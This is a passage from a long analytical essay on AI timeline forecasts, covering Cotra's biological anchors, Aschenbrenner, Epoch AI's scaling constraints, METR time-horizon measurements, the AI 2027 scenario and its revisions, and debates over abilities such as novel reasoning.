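The best defence of Cotra's report comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, where she wrote it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he reads the forecast as a rough latest date for transformative AI. He argues that once a company can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will build transformative AI that way or find a cheaper way first. This answers much of Yudkowsky's complaint, but it also means the report can't support the five-year claim, because a latest date of 2050 is no evidence that transformative AI won't arrive before 2029.

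Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if brute force works at all. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's ability, however much computing power it received. That prediction now looks wrong, though companies have since added training methods that he didn't address.

The dispute reopened in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), inviting readers to refute his view that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad timelines and promoted them. In the comments, one defender pointed out that Cotra had foreseen training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, whereas the superforecasters, making their forecasts two years after hers, expected far less. Another noted that Yudkowsky had bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and doubted that Cotra's forecast had aged worse than his. Yudkowsky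 replied that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong number.

Kokotajlo added that he had once changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could yield 2030 or 2050, its users didn't admit that their intuitions came first. Kokotajlo replied that in his case, playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

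Alexander, writing more favourably about Cotra in February 2026, thinks she had the right method and one badly wrong input. He argues that the strange anchors at the two extremes roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging removes random error only when each estimate has some connection to the truth. If an economist's forecast for next year included a chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of helpful aliens, the two might cancel, but a prime minister would still distrust the rest of the forecast.

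Both have a point, because they are judging different halves of the model. Cotra's forecast of steady, measurable growth held up well once other researchers had corrected the rates. Her estimate of the requirement is still untested, since nobody has yet trained an AI that meets her definition. Alexander observes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what informed people now expect, but agreement between forecasts doesn't show that either is right.

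### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured the distance to AGI using earlier models rather than the human brain. He judged that GPT-2 in 2019 was about as capable as a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 about as capable as a bright high-school student. He then asked how much effective compute separated the two models, and when developers would have added that much again.

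He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Raw computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Over the four years to the end of 2027, he expected two or three orders of magnitude from bigger computers and one to three from better algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, a factor of 100,000. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", the removal of handicaps that kept models from using the ability they already had. A chatbot that has to answer at once, without tools or any memory of earlier conversations, does worse than the same model would if it could work through a problem at length on a computer.

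Aschenbrenner considered it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Like Cotra, he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall once spending could no longer grow so fast, and he thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the 2020s than in any later decade.

His growth rates were about right. Half an order of magnitude a year from each source makes a factor of ten a year, and Epoch AI measured 10.7. The weak step in his argument is inferring a given ability from a given amount of effective compute.

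### From computing power to ability

Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as computing power C increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. This "scaling law" underlies most compute-based forecasts and has held over many orders of magnitude, but it doesn't predict when lower error will enable a model to run an experiment.

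Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in *AI Scaling Myths*, published the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay. They argued that users care about what a model can do, and that no law predicts which abilities will appear at which scale. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

Aschenbrenner bridged the gap by comparing models to students of different ages, but the comparison mostly reflects the tests that GPT-4 could pass. A bright high-school student can also hold down a summer job and get better at it, which GPT-4 couldn't. If GPT-4 resembled a high-school student only in its exam results, an equal jump would lead to an AI with an expert's exam results, which may still be well short of doing an AI researcher's job. The other abilities would have to come from unhobbling, which nobody can reliably measure in orders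 of magnitude.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, doesn't fit either side's argument well. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes an estimate that its training took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, against 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is two and a half times as many, whereas growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have produced about a sixteenfold increase. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. Yet AI's abilities had risen faster since 2024 than before, largely because companies trained models to reason at length before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that ability doesn't simply follow scale, but progress sped up when a forecast based only on training operations would have predicted a slowdown.

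### Limits on power, chips and data

*AI Scaling Myths* also argued that scaling would soon run out. Like Irpan, Narayanan and Kapoor worried about a shortage of text, but they doubted that models could write what was missing. They thought model-written text was better for filling particular gaps than for replacing human writing in bulk. Customers also wanted cheap models, which pushed companies to build smaller ones.

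Two months later, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Central estimate, in operations | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
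| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint. Sevilla and colleagues thought a single site might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a developer who linked sites in several regions could use 2 to 45 gigawatts. Chip production depends more on packaging the chips and making their fast memory than on printing them. The data estimate has such a wide range because it includes images, video and synthetic data as well as text. Latency is a delay that buying more chips can't remove, because a network's layers have to run one after another and the chips have to wait for each other's results.

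A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It would fit the existing trend, in which the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. But it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the study left open whether anyone would spend that much.

By late 2026, companies were spending on roughly that scale, and construction was roughly on schedule. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September, already close to the bottom of the range for 2030. But a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 6 gigawatts, so developers would have to expand their sites sixfold in four years or train across several at once.

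The supply of chips looks like a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply must rise by 60% a year, or more than sixfold by 2030. A company can keep its largest run growing that fast for a while by training for longer or by using chips that would otherwise serve customers, but it needs the revenue from those customers to pay for the chips.

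Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about data therefore looks premature, because power and chips are likely to run short before data does. Their warning about cost was more accurate. Companies did favour cheaper models in 2025, as the modest size of GPT-5 suggests, but they still spent more in total, and part of the money went into training that needs less human text.

Sevilla and colleagues' estimate also allows a better comparison with Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, then 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 are equivalent to about 10³⁴ with 2020 algorithms, slightly below her medium-horizon anchor. On the same trends, the 2028 figure is about 8 × 10³¹, just short of her short-horizon anchor. Only about 10 to 15% of her 2020 probability distribution lies below that figure. So even with the corrected growth rates, her anchors make transformative AI before 2029 unlikely,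 and godlike AI less likely still. The calculation assumes that developers carry out the largest training run they can and that algorithms keep improving past the ceilings Cotra set for them. It also depends on her anchors, which may be unrelated to the computing power actually needed.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached by far the lowest estimate of anyone who published a full calculation. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting contests. They entered their paper in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 on the chance of AGI by 2043. They listed ten things that all have to happen, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

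| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delay prompted by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
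| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The first five multiply to 1.06% and the last five to 37.7%, which leaves 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Two standard mistakes in such a calculation are leaving out alternative routes to the same result and forgetting that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. They say they avoided both, and in places they clearly did. For example, they expect a world that already has AGI to build chip factories much faster and to face a higher risk of war.

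A small bias in the same direction at every step is harder to rule out, and it compounds. Doubling the odds of each step turns 60% into 75% and 90% into about 95%, which are reasonable changes, but it raises the product to 3.3%, eight times the original.

Two of the steps also depend on the same guess about how many operations per second the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹, so they think low running costs are unlikely, and they use the same figure to work out how many chips the world would need. Both steps become far easier with Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵. If both were certain, the overall probability would be about 5%, more than ten times their estimate. The objection to long chains is therefore fair here, but correcting for it wouldn't by itself make transformative AGI by 2043 likely.

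The definition matters more for the five-year claim. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that does nearly all valuable work, including manual work, at human cost or less, and they take this to mean AI already in use on a large scale. They state explicitly that an expensive superhuman AGI wouldn't count. Godlike AI in one data centre needs no cheap robots, no $25 wage and no worldwide expansion of chip factories. Without those three steps, their own numbers give

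0.60 × 0.40 × 0.377 ≈ 9% by 2043.

Spread evenly over the twenty years, that is a little over 2% for any five-year period. That is still low, and it supports the five-year claim much better than Cotra's report does. But the estimate now depends mainly on the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for fast learning, rather than on the detailed work on chips, energy and factories that fills much of the paper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin their explanations of both percentages with "Hard to say".

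## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much of it an ability requires. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI can already do and extending the trend. Eli Lifland, the Samotsvety forecaster, did this in December 2024, in an online discussion where someone had asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close. The questioner complained that people with short timelines mostly appealed to intuition or to what company staff believed. Lifland started from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

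### From a test to a research job

RE-Bench consists of seven difficult engineering tasks from machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours of work for a person. The tasks have a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, and human machine-learning engineers also attempted them, so their results can be compared directly with those of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the pass mark for an AI at the average score of the human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. An AI that passes has matched a typical expert's day of well-defined work, which is much less than running a research programme.

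Lifland's endpoint was AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would without any AI newer than 2024's. He thought AI would get there if it could do nearly all research engineering and choose experiments at least as well as the median researcher at an AI company. He gave roughly even odds that AI would reach the top of RE-Bench by the end of 2025. Then he listed the main gaps between that and the endpoint:

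- Real projects take much longer than eight hours.
- They give slower and vaguer feedback.
- They involve large codebases.
- AI has to become much cheaper or faster than the people it replaces.

He also allowed for gaps nobody had thought of. For each gap, he estimated how long AI would take to cross it at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusted for expected changes in computing power and for the help AI would give. He found it quite plausible that AI would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year or so later. Godlike AI before 2029 was possible, but only if progress was faster than his argument suggested. He said the crossing times were the most important part of the argument and the part he was least sure of.

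A programmer in the same discussion thought those times would be too short. He argued that companies improve what they can measure, and a "gap" is by definition something they can't measure well, so progress on tests is a biased guide to progress on gaps. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would beat him in a coding competition but couldn't do his job for even an hour without constant help. He struggled to name what it lacked, but suggested "taste" or "agency".

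Another participant pointed out that no task in RE-Bench requires inventing a new approach to AI. If AGI needs one, automating the engineering might not help much. Lifland replied that he was forecasting the speed of research, whatever the research consisted of, though he conceded that his method is weaker if nearly all progress comes from rare new ideas. Both objections are good reasons to widen the forecast, but they don't give a date. Lifland's argument had the advantage that anyone could check it as AI crossed the gaps.

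### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced a way to measure the first gap, length. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 small steps that take a person seconds. The easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

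METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then ran each AI about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

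The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A ratio of five means that β is about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would then succeed on 14% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks, so it would still fail one in five tasks that are much shorter than its horizon.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over those six years it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clarity of this trend as a sign that the measure captures something real.

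People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

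### One hour to one month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a month of work, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. The number of doublings from there is

log₂(167) ≈ 7.4.

These doublings would take 52 months at seven months each, ending in mid-2029, or 30 months at four months each, ending in the autumn of 2027. Reaching the same task length at 80% success would require another fivefold increase, or 2.3 more doublings.

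| AI completes month-long software tasks | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the time | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2027 |
| 80% of the time | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 |

The seven-month trend therefore fitted the five-year claim well, because AI that sometimes finishes a month's programming in 2029 is far from godlike. On the four-month trend, AI would reach that point sooner, leaving about a year before 2029 for the further progress needed to become godlike. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that growth had sped up since 2024, but they had only seven leading models from that period and put little confidence in the faster rate.

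Errors in the horizon matter less than errors in the doubling rate. If every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would come 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months on the slow trend and 13 months on the fast one.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidy. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, while real work involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that nobody has written down. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But it was improving at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half. That is reassuring for the trend, though even the messier tasks in the sample weren't very messy.

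The human times also come from people who were new to the project. When METR tried some of its own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI's results matched what the contractors' times predicted. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer a month of work (167 hours) might take an expert who knows the code 9 to 33 hours, or between a day and most of a week.

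Forecasters also haven't agreed on how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could in principle have an infinite horizon, since it wouldn't fail more often on longer tasks. If so, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The 7.4 doublings then take 22 months instead of 30, and infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. Forecasters who accept all of METR's data can therefore still differ by years, depending on whether they expect this acceleration.

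### What later measurements showed

By August 2025 the horizon was growing faster than the long-run trend, though more slowly than some had expected. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought eight hours by then was a real possibility. He put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

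Then METR changed the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The revised horizons fell for old models and rose for new ones, which made the trend steeper:

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
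| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days on both suites, but changing the tasks shortened the recent doubling time by a fifth without any change in the models. A figure such as "four months" is therefore approximate. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

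Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason for caution. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 probably came from crossing this flat stretch. Later growth can't be explained this way, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both lie above it. The horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between them, doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

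Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal difference in speed between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

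Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached five. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI was succeeding at so many of the tasks that the test barely separated strong models. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

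That November, METR extended the test with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, two more doublings would take the horizon from 40 hours to a working month in the summer of 2027, slightly ahead of the fast schedule in the worked example.

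Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the programmer's reply to Lifland.

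The evidence hardest to reconcile with the trend comes from AI companies' internal data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he extrapolated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for real work.

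Naam estimated the long horizons from a general index of AI ability because METR had no reliable measurements in that range, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. As critics told him, some of the real requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete. And if the companies timed staff who already knew the code, that familiarity alone could explain a factor of 5 to 18. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain entirely in these ways. He also found that the gap widened between June and October, which is more damaging to forecasts than its size. A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecast date by about 20 months if horizons double every four months, whereas a widening gap means that the real-world horizon is growing more slowly than the one on the chart.

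### AI 2027 and the models behind it

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario directly contradicts the five-year claim. However, its writers considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later, so it was not quite a forecast that this would happen. Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030 for superhuman coding. Their model gave December 2028, but he added time for mistakes that he couldn't identify.

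In December 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder became late 2029, about three years later than in the scenario, and Lifland's became early 2032, about five years later. The new model converted the horizon an Automated Coder would need into the effective compute required to reach it. Kokotajlo set that horizon at three years of human work at 80% success. He and Lifland estimated that the horizon was currently doubling every 5.5 months.

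Three months later, AI Futures switched to version 1.1 of METR's test and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one. His median forecast moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

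A rough calculation shows how much each change contributes. AI had an 80% horizon of about three hours in April 2026. Reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) would take 11 doublings, which is 60 months at 5.5 months each. Cutting the doubling time to four months takes off 16 months, and cutting the requirement to one working year takes off another 6. That leaves 38 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. Kokotajlo's date was a year earlier because he expected later doublings to come faster. The faster doubling time was based on data, but the lower requirement was a personal judgment about one model.

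By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other measures. One was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and d is the doubling time of u − 1, then the wait is

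d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's values were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. These give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The target is clearer than with horizons, but the starting uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the answers averaged 4. If Kokotajlo's other values are kept the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

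All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he chose the inputs for each of them. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admitted that they might have steered towards their existing views anyway. Their final forecasts, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, were still far apart:

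| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The group hadn't made this assumption consistently before, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, after METR estimated how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic.

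Kokotajlo's median had shifted earlier by two years within eight months, mostly because models turned out better than expected. Given how fast it moved, his original error bars were probably too narrow.

### Marking the scenario

*AI 2027* made concrete predictions that its writers could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and by July 2026 newer data had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI personal assistants would exist but struggle to find users.

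| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve one uses. The graph published with the scenario showed an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader pointed out that GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August 2025. Measured against that graph, progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace. But the graph contained an error and didn't show what the model predicted. Measured against a central run of the model, progress ran at 104% of the predicted pace. It's reasonable to hold forecasters to the graph they published,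 since readers saw it, but the corrected curve is a better test of whether the method works.

Whether the five-year claim holds depends on the pace. The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives. At 65% of that pace, the same events take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, they take 44 months and end in December 2028. The pace must be below about 73% for superintelligence to arrive in 2029 or later, so the two grades that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

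That calculation slows every part of the story equally, which they don't expect. Growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow, and when they allowed for this at the 65% pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They also scored their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even in February. Some predictions in the later chapters have done less well. The mid-2026 chapter has China merging its AI projects and making the race for chips a national priority, but by August the group saw no sign of that.

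## Which missing abilities would have changed expectations

The programmer who answered Lifland struggled to name what Claude lacked. Other sceptics named a human ability that they thought language models lacked. They argued that AI couldn't match or surpass people without it, and that nobody knew how to supply it. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI.

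An argument from a missing ability supports the five-year claim only if the ability is both necessary for godlike AI and more than five years away. Sceptics mostly argued that the ability was necessary, and often assumed that it would take a long time to develop. The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about how long such abilities take to develop.

### Reasoning through unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought language models mostly recalled patterns from their training. He regarded intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in 2019 he published a test of it, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solve most of these puzzles without preparation, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model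 in mid-2024, scored about 5%. Chollet thought an AI that matched people on the test would have shown some ability to handle problems unlike those in its training data.

Another reason for doubt was that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wyeth (2025) argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that training a model to predict the next token makes deliberating across many tokens almost impossible for it. A reader pointed out that training also shapes the model's internal state at each token to help with much later tokens, and Wyeth conceded that this undermined an important part of his argument. A narrower limit remains, because a network with L layers can do only about L computing steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes n tokens of notes and reads them back, it can do up to n × L steps.

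OpenAI built o1, which it released in preview in September 2024, to use that extra room. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* outlines how such models are trained. Researchers collect problems whose answers a computer can grade, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts them while writing out long chains of reasoning. The researchers then train it further on the chains that led to correct answers, so it learns to reason in ways that work. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who took part in that debate, thinks this removes an important limit. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write, and one trained on human ratings is limited by what the raters can recognise as good, but neither limit applies where a computer can grade the answer.

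In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which had more of the same training. It did far better on ARC-AGI and on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days:

| | ARC-AGI | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5% | Under 2% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 21% | Under 2% |
| o3, December 2024 | 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing | 25% |

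Demski shortened his timeline after o1 because it showed that companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing good results. He came to put the chance of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%.

Others saw no general advance. OpenAI had trained the test version of o3 on many of the public ARC-AGI practice puzzles, and Epoch AI later found that the version OpenAI sold scored only about 10% on FrontierMath. In March 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, released a harder set of puzzles, on which o3 scored about 3%. Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, wrote that month that he would have expected such training to produce a compact method of reasoning that a model could apply for as long as a problem required. Instead, each model seemed able to reason only up to some limit, and extending that limit took more training. He predicted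 that the gains would be largely confined to subjects where answers are easy to check, and that AI agents would fail outside the environments they had practised in. He was about 80% confident in this overall picture.

Results from ARC Prize's next test are some evidence against the last of those predictions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the strongest models of spring 2026. The models often correctly identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

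A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second setup, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because even an AI that eventually solved a game might have to explore far more.

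That is strong evidence against the view that models can only recall, but weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success is still easy to check. Models still recall answers when they should be reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the famous version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted a false premise.

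### Producing new ideas

Wyeth also argued that language models had memorised more than any person could but had never made a new connection in any science. Demski answered with a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis until a model suggested a fix that he couldn't find anywhere online. Another reader asked what Wyeth would think if a model became the lead author of a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth replied that this "would completely change my mind" if the results were true and at least somewhat novel.

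The reader thought it odd to demand this of AGI when most people could never do it. Wyeth answered that most people don't have a model's knowledge, and that anything that knew so much and still discovered nothing must lack some ability. He also had a more modest test, though he was less certain about it. He didn't think models could manage a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week or a month.

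Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, cared more about where ideas come from than about results. He argued that a child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and then learns the word, while a model copies the concept from people who already have it. He saw no reason to conclude from AI's progress on familiar tasks that it would soon do truly novel ones. His distinction is hard to test because either process could produce the same result.

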